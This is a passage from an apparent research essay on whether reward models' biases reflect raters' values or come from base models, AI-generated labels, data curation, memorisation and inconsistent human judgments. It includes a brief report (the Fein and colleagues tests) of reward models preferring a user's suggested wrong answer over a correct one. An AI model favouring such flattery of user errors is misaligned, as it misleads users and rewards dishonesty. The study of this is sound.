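The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tests a reward model the usual way, on held-out pairs from its own dataset, would see little sign that the model had confused the two qualities. The problem is realistic because the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, UltraFeedback.

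Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give two conditions for treating a pattern in the labels as a cause of the choices. Every relevant combination of features has to occur in the data, and nothing about the raters may influence both which pairs they see and what they prefer. The second condition fails whenever people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask technical questions, get answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people. The labels would then show a preference for jargon without showing whether laypeople share it.

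In a worst-case test, researchers trained models on data in which one group of simulated raters judged only helpfulness, on ordinary requests, and another judged only harmlessness, on prompts from the harmlessness data. The training data identified which group each label came from. Every model scored just under 55% when predicting what each group would choose on the other's prompts, barely better than guessing.

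### Turning labels into written principles

The second automatic method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), summarises a dataset as a list of rules. In Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by a written "constitution". The inverse method starts with labels that people have already given and looks for the constitution that would best reproduce them.

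A language model reads one pair at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. Findeis and colleagues discard principles that seldom apply or that lead to the wrong vote too often, and the best remaining principles become the constitution. To test the constitution, they give it to a language model and count how many of the raters' choices the model reproduces.

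High agreement in this test can be misleading. On human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because its preferences resembled those of the raters. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. A constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs raised this to 66%, an improvement that had to come from information in the labels.

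Some of the principles agree with WIMHF's results. "Emphasizes neutrality over providing information" predicted the preferred response in 58% of the PRISM pairs to which it applied, but in only 41% on LMArena. Others are odd as statements of value. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted the preferred response 57% of the time on LMArena and 58% in PRISM. Few raters would give that as a reason. They more likely chose the response with more information, which the language model then described as too long.

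Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared it with the older Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets. When each method's ten were used together to predict the labels, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the preference against refusals on LMArena. When both methods' features were used together, however, 21 of its principles still added information.

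### One dataset, several constitutions

A list of principles doesn't specify which matters more when they conflict, for example when one favours detail and another favours brevity. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Findeis, examined this gap in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using three datasets and six language models.

Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%. The language model matched the human choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for voting, but Clifford and colleagues point out that it can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences. When it does, part of its accuracy comes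 from those preferences rather than from the principles or the raters.

The meaning of a single principle also depends on the reader. When two language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favoured. One model repeating the task agreed with itself 81% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

The most serious problem for anyone studying raters is that one dataset can yield several constitutions, or sets of principles. From PRISM's labels, DeepSeek v3.1 derived principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini derived others about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. The first set reproduced 65.7% of new choices and the second 66.0%, so two auditors could describe the same raters quite differently with about equally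 good evidence.

Clifford and colleagues reduced some of these problems by testing candidate principles early and rewriting the mediocre ones. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%, but agreement between different language models barely improved. WIMHF avoids the problem of weighing principles by estimating each effect with a regression, but it still relies on a language model to name the features.

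### Correlates and causes

Both methods find correlates of choice, meaning features that chosen responses have more often than rejected ones, but neither shows that a feature caused anyone's choice. Findeis and colleagues say so in their paper and in a warning built into their software, and Movva and colleagues say so in a footnote. A correspondence audit can show causation because it assigns names to résumés at random. In a preference dataset, a language model wrote both responses and each feature appears alongside many others, of which controlling for length removes only one.

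Comparing raters can rule out some explanations for their choices. Wedgwood and colleagues had three language models judge 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already judged. All three models tended to choose responses that stressed concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility, while people tended to reject them. Because the models and people judged the same pairs, the difference must come from the judges and not from how the responses were produced, although the judges may have been reacting to another feature that went with concreteness. A correlation also doesn't show whether a rater chose sincerely or would choose the same response tomorrow, and an average over all the raters can hide disagreement between groups.

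### When does a reward model add anything?

Researchers who have the preference labels can directly count which kinds of response raters chose. Using a reward model instead adds the base model's influence and the randomness of training to that evidence. Researchers may still need a reward model because the labels are usually secret.

A reward model also picks up patterns that a short list of features misses. In HH-RLHF, these patterns make up most of what is predictable. Some may depend on the prompt, which WIMHF leaves out when it compares responses. But an auditor would still have to guess which features make the reward model's predictions better and test them one at a time.

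A reward model is useful mainly because an auditor can use it to score texts that aren't in the dataset. The labels in Community Alignment can't separate a dislike of sustainability from a dislike of irrelevant advice if the two nearly always occurred together. An auditor could write two versions of travel advice for a user who asked for low-carbon options, one that includes them and one that doesn't, and compare the scores. If the model scored the version without them higher, it would have learned to penalize sustainability even when the user asked for it. The test wouldn't show what the raters wanted, since they never saw such a pair.

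## Does a reward model's lean come from its raters or from elsewhere?

If a reward model scores a response lower for mentioning sustainability, or for being in dialect, the raters are only one possible source of that lean. The base model may have had it before it was trained on labels. The feature may be correlated in the preference data with something else that the labels reward, such as truth. Another AI model may have made the labels. Training can also turn a weak tendency in the labels into a strong one in the scores.

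### The base model

In the one-word test by Christian and colleagues, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and one based on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, so the labels could not explain the difference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested whether this difference between Gemma and Llama holds across ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3.

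The test uses word lists that psychologists compiled to measure values in ordinary writing. One pair of lists covers *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, relationships with other people (love, family, friendship). Each reward model scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing in slightly different wordings, such as "What, in a single word, is the greatest thing of all time?", and half asked for the worst. The "worst" prompts control for words that a model scores highly whatever the question, for example because they are common.

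When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher-ranking family would rank higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

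Both groups of models ranked more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second word list covers five moral themes. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the question about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both questions, so these differences may have more to do with how familiar the words are to each base model than with values.

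The ten models are not independent observations. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. Similar data makes the base model a more likely cause of the split, but it also means fewer separate cases support that explanation.

### The same split before any labels

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can rank words by how likely the model is to answer with them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* did this for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and found the same split, including the same reversal for the worst thing, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. If the split reflects anyone's values, they are those of the people who wrote the pretraining text or the developers who selected it.

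The researchers also compared the two language models directly. Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities according to a reward, so the change from one model to another can be read as the effect of an implicit reward. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it probability q, that reward is proportional to log q − log p, apart from a constant for each prompt. The plain difference of logarithms overstates the importance of words that neither model would ever use. A junk word with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ gets a difference of 9.2, while a word whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 gets only −1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

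score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk word now scores almost zero, and the other word scores −0.44. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

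### A planted value

To choose this formula, the researchers trained a model to express a known value and tested which of eight candidate formulas could detect it. They picked ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy", and trained Gemma 2 2B to give them as answers to questions about the best thing. Training made 50 passes through 360 prompt-and-answer pairs. Afterwards, the model answered each of nine new prompts with one of the ten words.

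The researchers then compared this model with the original. When the prompts used the chat format from training, the chosen formula ranked all ten planted words in its top ten. Of the ten categories in the moral word list, only the planted one received a nonzero score.

This experiment is the closest the paper comes to a test with a known answer, but it doesn't test whether raters' values can be inferred from a reward model. The researchers planted the value in a language model by training it on the words themselves, then recovered it from that model's probabilities. Nobody with known values chose between responses, and no reward model learned from such choices. The planted value was also extreme, in that the model gave hardly any other answer. A rater's mild preference for tradition would be much harder to recover from thousands of choices about topics such as recipes and landlords.

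### Different base models with identical data

Publicly released reward models differ in many ways besides the base model, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. One dataset was version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, with about 77,000 pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, from which they drew subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

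In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. As the gap narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The labels therefore affected how the models scored these words but didn't fully remove the initial difference between them.

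More data reduced the gap, and which dataset it came from made little difference. The researchers estimate that closing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. That figure doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on about 100,000 pairs.

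The gap was also striking in a group of public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that keeps the base model's word-prediction layer and adds a penalty when training damages the model's ability to write, which may preserve more of the base model's leans. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in their own models instead of the whole network, and this too may have kept those models closer to their starting points.

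Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models trained on far more data. Skywork AI had trained its second generation of reward models on the same 26 million pairs, starting from different base models. Fein and colleagues took factual questions that each model got right and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The model based on Qwen3 8B preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B did so 31% of the time.

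The two models also differed in how they scored statements of confidence. An ideal reward model would reward "confidence: high" after correct answers and "confidence: low" after wrong ones. The correlation between the confidence a model rewarded and the correctness of the answer was 0.18 for the Qwen-based model and 0.35 for the Llama-based one. There was only one model of each kind, so chance in training could explain part of these differences. Still, they suggest that reward models with different base models are not interchangeable, even when trained on the same 26 million pairs.

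### A political lean from true and false statements

An older experiment found a political lean in reward models whose training labels did not reflect anyone's opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They used 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, meant to be similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

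The most obvious explanation was that the raters had preferred left-leaning responses. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on pairs of statements, one true and one false. Their four datasets covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple statements generated by language models. For each dataset, they trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left.

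Fulay and colleagues checked whether the lean came from political content in the facts or from the style in which they were written. A keyword search found political content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, including 35 items about climate change among the scientific facts. The researchers removed this material before training the models they report. Style could matter if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, because a model could then learn to penalise the word. To test for such effects, they trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed the same lean as the large models on the generated facts, so style probably explains the result there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the large models, but it would miss any stylistic pattern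 longer than three words.

The lean also varied by topic. The models trained on facts favoured the left most strongly on labor unions, but favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. A general preference for one side would have produced a more even pattern.

Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. The later work on base models may explain it, since it shows that reward models can inherit value-laden associations from pretraining. Suppose that Pythia represents true statements as similar to encyclopedia articles and scientific reports, and that left-leaning statements about energy resemble such texts more than right-leaning ones do. Training on facts would then raise the scores of left-leaning statements about energy along with those of true statements, even though no label concerned politics.

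That explanation remains untested. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used neither political statements nor Pythia models. A simple version of it, in which the base model passes on its own left lean, also fits poorly with earlier research that Fulay and colleagues cite, which found that base models tended to lean right until developers fine-tuned them. The lean could instead have come from the base model's associations combined with the subject of the training data. For anyone studying raters, the experiment mainly shows that a left-leaning reward model is not by itself evidence of left-leaning raters, since the same kind of lean appeared in models trained on people's preferences and in models trained on facts.

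### Who made the labels?

In many well-known cases the "raters" behind a reward model were mostly not people. The Skywork collection is a good example because it underlies many of the best open reward models, including those in several of the studies above. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where its 81,973 original pairs came from:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided which response was better |
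|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of each response's helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule about refusing |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as human-annotated, but its labels only mark whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. The Skywork team used a rule to turn these labels into preference pairs, ranking the refusal higher for harmful prompts and the compliant response higher for harmless ones. The team then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of its reward model already ranked correctly. A Skywork-trained model's preference for refusing dangerous requests therefore reflects the developers' rule, regardless of which responses the annotators would have chosen.

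People judged how good the responses were in only the remaining 9% of pairs. The subject matter limits the evidence further, because half of the Magpie pairs are about mathematics and another 14% are about programming, topics that offer few chances to express a view on family or freedom.

The largest share of the labels also came from a model built on a base model. ArmoRM was built from Llama 3, and it scored responses written by Llama models. When the Gemma-based model in the identical-data experiment raised its scores for agency words, it was learning mostly from ArmoRM's scores. Those scores can't fully explain the change, because the experiment's Llama-based model moved toward communion words on the same data. But neither change is good evidence of what any human rater valued.

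It also changes the meaning of an earlier result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found a slight leaning toward jargon in training pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair used lists or similar structure, the labels also favoured that response 65.5% of the time. The paper describes these labels as human, but unless the sample was very unusual, ArmoRM produced most of them. The comparison with new human judges still shows that the trained models disagree with people, but not that the models exaggerated a human taste for jargon.

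Other large collections are similar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that includes UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP. SHP is the collection of Reddit comments that Kumar and colleagues used, and its labels come from people, but only through upvotes.

The second Skywork collection relies even more on machines. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about one million pairs, including every pair with an original human label. People checked some of the labels in this stage, and language models labelled other pairs after seeing similar examples that people had checked. The second stage supplied the remaining 25 million or so, about 96% of the total, and involved no human annotation. A pair kept its existing label if the current reward model agreed with it. Otherwise,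 language models chose the label, again guided by human-checked examples, so people influenced these labels only indirectly. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that Demir and colleagues tested with prompts mentioning white and Black people was trained on this collection, so its lean is weak evidence about the values of any group of raters.

Even the human labels in the first stage were made with AI help. Annotators saw guidelines that a language model had written for each pair and could use search engines and AI assistants, although they made the final judgment. Liu and colleagues found that data people had checked using only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the generated guidelines and other notes, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, including the tools. Developers therefore have good reason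 to replace raters' first reactions with researched answers, but the resulting labels contain less information about the raters.

AI-made labels may still reflect human values indirectly, since people's feedback shaped GPT-4. But an outsider would be measuring an unknown group of people through two models instead of one. PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference are better datasets for this purpose because people judged the responses in all four.

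Developers also influence the scores by choosing which pairs to keep. In Fein and colleagues' tests, an older reward model picked the correct answer to a mathematics question more often when that answer was padded from about 170 words to about 480. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. The newer models' bias against long answers therefore more likely comes from this curation than from the raters, but an auditor who looked only at the scores would conclude that raters dislike long answers.

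### Shortcuts learned in training

When people did make every label, a reward model can still learn something other than what they cared about. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained 25 reward models on different random subsets of each dataset's raters, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. For each pair they then calculated

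memorisation = (average probability of the rater's choice if the pair was in training) − (average probability if it was not)

Suppose a rater chose a one-word answer over a long one. If the 20 models trained on this choice give it an average probability of 0.8, and the five models not trained on it give it 0.3, the memorisation is the difference, 0.5. The 20 models have learned the choice as an exception, and their general rule still favours the long answer. If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.85, the memorisation is only 0.05, and the models could have predicted the choice from other pairs.

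Verhoeven and colleagues described every response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and checked which features were associated with memorisation. The clearest general rules the models learned were to favour length and compliance. The models predicted unseen choices well when the rater had picked the longer or more complex response, or the one that did what the user asked. When the rater had picked a brief response or a refusal, the models mostly had to memorise that choice.

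Such rules begin with the raters, who chose longer and more compliant responses more often than not. But the models apply the rules to new texts even where they don't fit, without the exceptions that raters made. Auditors always test reward models on new texts, so they may correctly find that raters favored longer responses but overestimate how much length mattered to them.

Other patterns came from the way the datasets were built. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of how the reward models behaved was which of the 21 language models had written a response. The reward models learned to score the style of popular models highly, and they predicted unseen pairs much less accurately when a rater had preferred a response from an unpopular model. In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters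 had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorised a trait of this recruitment wave. The raters may also have had different preferences, which those checks would not have detected.

A reward model's preference for particular writing styles can distort an audit. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models relative to the others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model, some language models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. If an auditor uses a language model to rewrite advice into standard English, the rewrite may gain or lose points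 for sounding like that model.

The pairs that could reveal the most about values seem to be among those that reward models learn only moderately well. Verhoeven and colleagues grouped PRISM's pairs by how well the models predicted them with and without training on them. The group in the middle on both measures contained responses that took a side on politically charged topics. Raters would have disagreed about these responses, so no single set of scores could match all their choices.

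These findings are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was held out from only five models. The reward models were also small, with one billion parameters, although a reduced version of the study with a larger base model led to the same conclusions.

### Why did different base models converge in one study?

The evidence on base models seems to conflict with a result from Kumar and colleagues. They trained reward models on Reddit votes, starting from seven different base models, and the reward models came to share the same leans.

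The amount of data can't explain the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues' models converged after roughly 10,000 pairs from a single forum, while the Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed after 77,000.

Part of the explanation is how the two studies measured a lean. Kumar and colleagues used win rates, which ignore the size of a difference. Suppose a cue lowers scores by an average of 0.5 in one model and raises them by an average of 0.5 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts in both. Training on labels that favour the cue then adds 1.5 to the average effect in each model.

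| | Score gap, model 1 | Score gap, model 2 | Win rate, model 1 | Win rate, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.5 | +0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| After training | +1.0 | +2.0 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The two models started far apart in win rate and ended in almost complete agreement, but their score gaps differ exactly as much as before. The study of Llama and Gemma compared how high each model ranked words among many others, which can reveal a remaining difference even when two models lean the same way.

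Kumar and colleagues' figures show that their models still differed. Averaged over all pairs of racial openings on the legal advice forum, the favoured statement won about 83% of the time with Falcon-7B as the base model and about 98% with Flan-T5-Large. Some of the apparent convergence may also be due to the change of method, from prompting the base models to reading the reward models' scores.

The cues also differed, which probably matters more. On a forum, whether a comment opens by talking about its writer can be related to how many votes it gets, so the votes could push every model in the same direction. Raters hardly ever choose between "love" and "freedom" as complete answers, especially in a dataset that is mostly mathematics and code. When labels contain little information about a feature, training on them leaves the base model's starting point mostly in place, as in the earlier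 example of spiritual and secular replies.

On this reading the two results are compatible. If two reward models learned from the same labels and still differ, the raters can't be the reason. If reward models with different base models share a lean, it may come from the labels or from something the base models have in common, such as similar pretraining text. Kumar and colleagues could largely rule out the second explanation because the same base models leaned the other way after training on Anthropic's data. This suggests that the direction of the lean depends on the dataset, though not necessarily on what its voters or raters thought of women or Black people.

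Dialect looks more like the one-word answers than the forum openings, because preference datasets contain so little of it. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested all scored machine-translated dialect lower, although they had been trained on different sets of labels. The lean is therefore more likely to come from something the models share, such as pretraining on mostly standard English, or from the translation's strange spellings. A low score for the dialect version of the deposit advice would be weak evidence that the raters were biased against dialect, at least until someone had trained other base models on the same labels and the same base model on other labels.

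## Do raters' labels show what raters value?

Suppose an auditor had the evidence that is missing for dialect, and several base models scored the dialect version of the deposit advice lower after training on one set of human labels, while none of them did after training on another. The lower scores would then come from the labels, and the raters would have tended to choose against dialect. They still may not have disliked it. Raters' choices depend partly on what they value, but also on their instructions, their guesses about which answer is correct and how tired they are, and the label records only the choice.

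### Whose rules do raters apply?

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences. They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They had also hired the raters, who were contractors, partly for agreeing with the researchers on a test task, so OpenAI's views influenced who did the labeling.

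OpenAI also told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user wanted help with a misleading advertisement, a rater following these rules could prefer a response that complied when labelling training data and one that refused in the final evaluations. Someone who saw only the training labels might conclude that the rater cares little about honesty.

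In NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters of multilingual responses to penalise answers in the wrong language, and raters of code to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style. If a reward model trained on these labels favours well-commented code, that is weak evidence of what the raters themselves like to read. NVIDIA also discarded pairs on which raters disagreed widely, partly because such tasks were probably too subjective, but those pairs may have been the most informative about differences in values.

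Even the strength of a preference may depend on the company that manages the raters. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and their combined verdict was most often that one response was "better". Another company, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters, whose combined verdict was most often a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to judge more firmly, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses.

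A controlled experiment shows that instructions can change people's choices while the underlying values stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes in a driving game with fixed scores of −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. A person can judge such routes by the points earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were, and the two standards sometimes favour different routes. Training people to use one standard moved their choices toward it. Rewording the question had an effect only for some standards and settings.

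Text has no agreed scoring rules, so the size of these effects may not carry over to chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such labels record what a rater thinks a machine should learn, which can differ from what the rater likes.

A guideline can explain why raters' labels favor a feature only if the guideline covers that feature. Labels that favor a feature the guidelines never mention are therefore better evidence about the raters. This distinction is hard to apply when the criteria are broad, because a rater can count almost any feature as "helpful".

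### Would the same rater choose the same way again?

If a choice expresses a value, the rater should usually make it again a few days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with ten people who had compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first called one response much better, and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

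These people had more reason than most paid raters to care which response they got. But the sample is small, and because the scale allowed "about the same", some of the changed answers may have been ties rather than reversals.

An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with a fairly strong preference. Suppose a rater picks their favourite response with probability p each time, and that ties don't occur. The chance of the same choice on both occasions is

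p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when p is 0.8. Such a rater would often contradict themselves but would still favour one response four times out of five.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some unstable answers don't express even a weak preference. They call an answer a *non-attitude* if the rater has no view, and a *constructed preference* if the rater makes it up on the spot. They distinguish both from *measurement artefacts*, which come from confusion or inattention, and from genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

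Ghafouri and colleagues looked for examples in PRISM, among raters who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

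The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions can't be applied to PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Greetings unsurprisingly produced non-attitudes, but a rater with no stable opinion of a greeting may have firm opinions about religion or honesty.

Wording matters for more serious content too. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in this dataset that asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and the other a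 score of 0.

### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects a group's verdict. They used three language models to sort PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores)

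A value near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

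This figure is weaker evidence of unstable values than it seems, because the measure doesn't compare repeated answers to the same request. Requests on the same theme can differ in severity. Suppose one rater scores a mild request about cruelty to animals 20 and a graphic one 90, while another scores both 90. The first rater varies more within the theme and so tends to count as less consistent, but may just be drawing a finer distinction. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

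According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed in the simulation when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many would change with a random half, so some of the reversals may just be close calls decided by small panels. Still, the result shows that an analyst's decision about which raters to trust can change the conclusions about harm drawn from a dataset. Removing unreliable raters in advance would be difficult, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

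Unstable labels also shrink the average gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed different shares of the labels in HH-RLHF, chosen at random, and trained reward models on the result. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, and reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A small score gap can therefore come from raters who care a little about a feature or from raters who care a lot but answer carelessly.

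### Could working conditions shift the labels?

Unlike careless errors, which weaken a pattern in the labels, errors that all go the same way can create one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress might cause such errors. Raters who work under pressure or read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses they would not choose when rested.

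Let p₀ be the chance that an unstressed rater chooses response A, and δ the change in that chance under stress. If a fraction f of the labels come from stressed raters, the overall share of labels for A is

(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% share becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise. A reward model that fitted this pair exactly would score A about 0.12 higher than B, since log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. If stress pushed some raters toward A and others equally far toward B, the average δ would be zero and the share would stay at 50%.

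Averaging over raters does not remove the shift, even if the raters are independent. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule or a stream of disturbing prompts may also give correlated labels, which makes the average less precise. The same problem arises in an audit when many comparisons are built on one template.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that stressed raters will favour responses that immediately validate a person's feelings and put off practical advice. They propose an audit that looks for this pattern in chatbots using 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline cases where a chatbot might either offer emotional support or refuse for safety reasons. Each chatbot answers every prompt at least five times, and software measures features such as how early the validation comes and how much there is compared with advice. These features should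 increase mainly on prompts about distress if the hypothesis is right, but on all kinds of prompt if training simply made the chatbot warmer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the audit can't identify stress as the cause, because a developer who deliberately trained a chatbot to comfort distressed users would produce the same pattern. Their planned pilot can't either, and is meant only to check that the measurements work. It compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model for which GPT-4o judged the newly generated preference pairs.

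Nobody has tested the hypothesis on raters, and the values of f and δ are only illustrative. The evidence that such work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation, where people screen violent or abusive material, with little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses. A better test would use timestamps and rater identities to see whether the same person's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. If the choices stayed stable once the analysis accounted for topic and changes in the guidelines, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

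### Belief or taste?

A rested rater who follows no rule about dialect and always gives the same answer could still choose against it for two reasons, which correspond to statistical and taste-based discrimination. One rater dislikes reading advice in dialect. Another doesn't mind it but guesses that its writer is less likely to know the law on deposits. In a simple model, the difference between the two responses in a rater's eyes is

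r(standard) − r(dialect) = t + kb

where t is the taste for standard English, b is how much more accurate the rater expects the standard version to be, and k is how much the rater cares about accuracy. The first rater has t = 1 and b = 0. The second has t = 0, k = 2 and b = 0.5. Both differences equal 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model both raters choose standard English 73% of the time.

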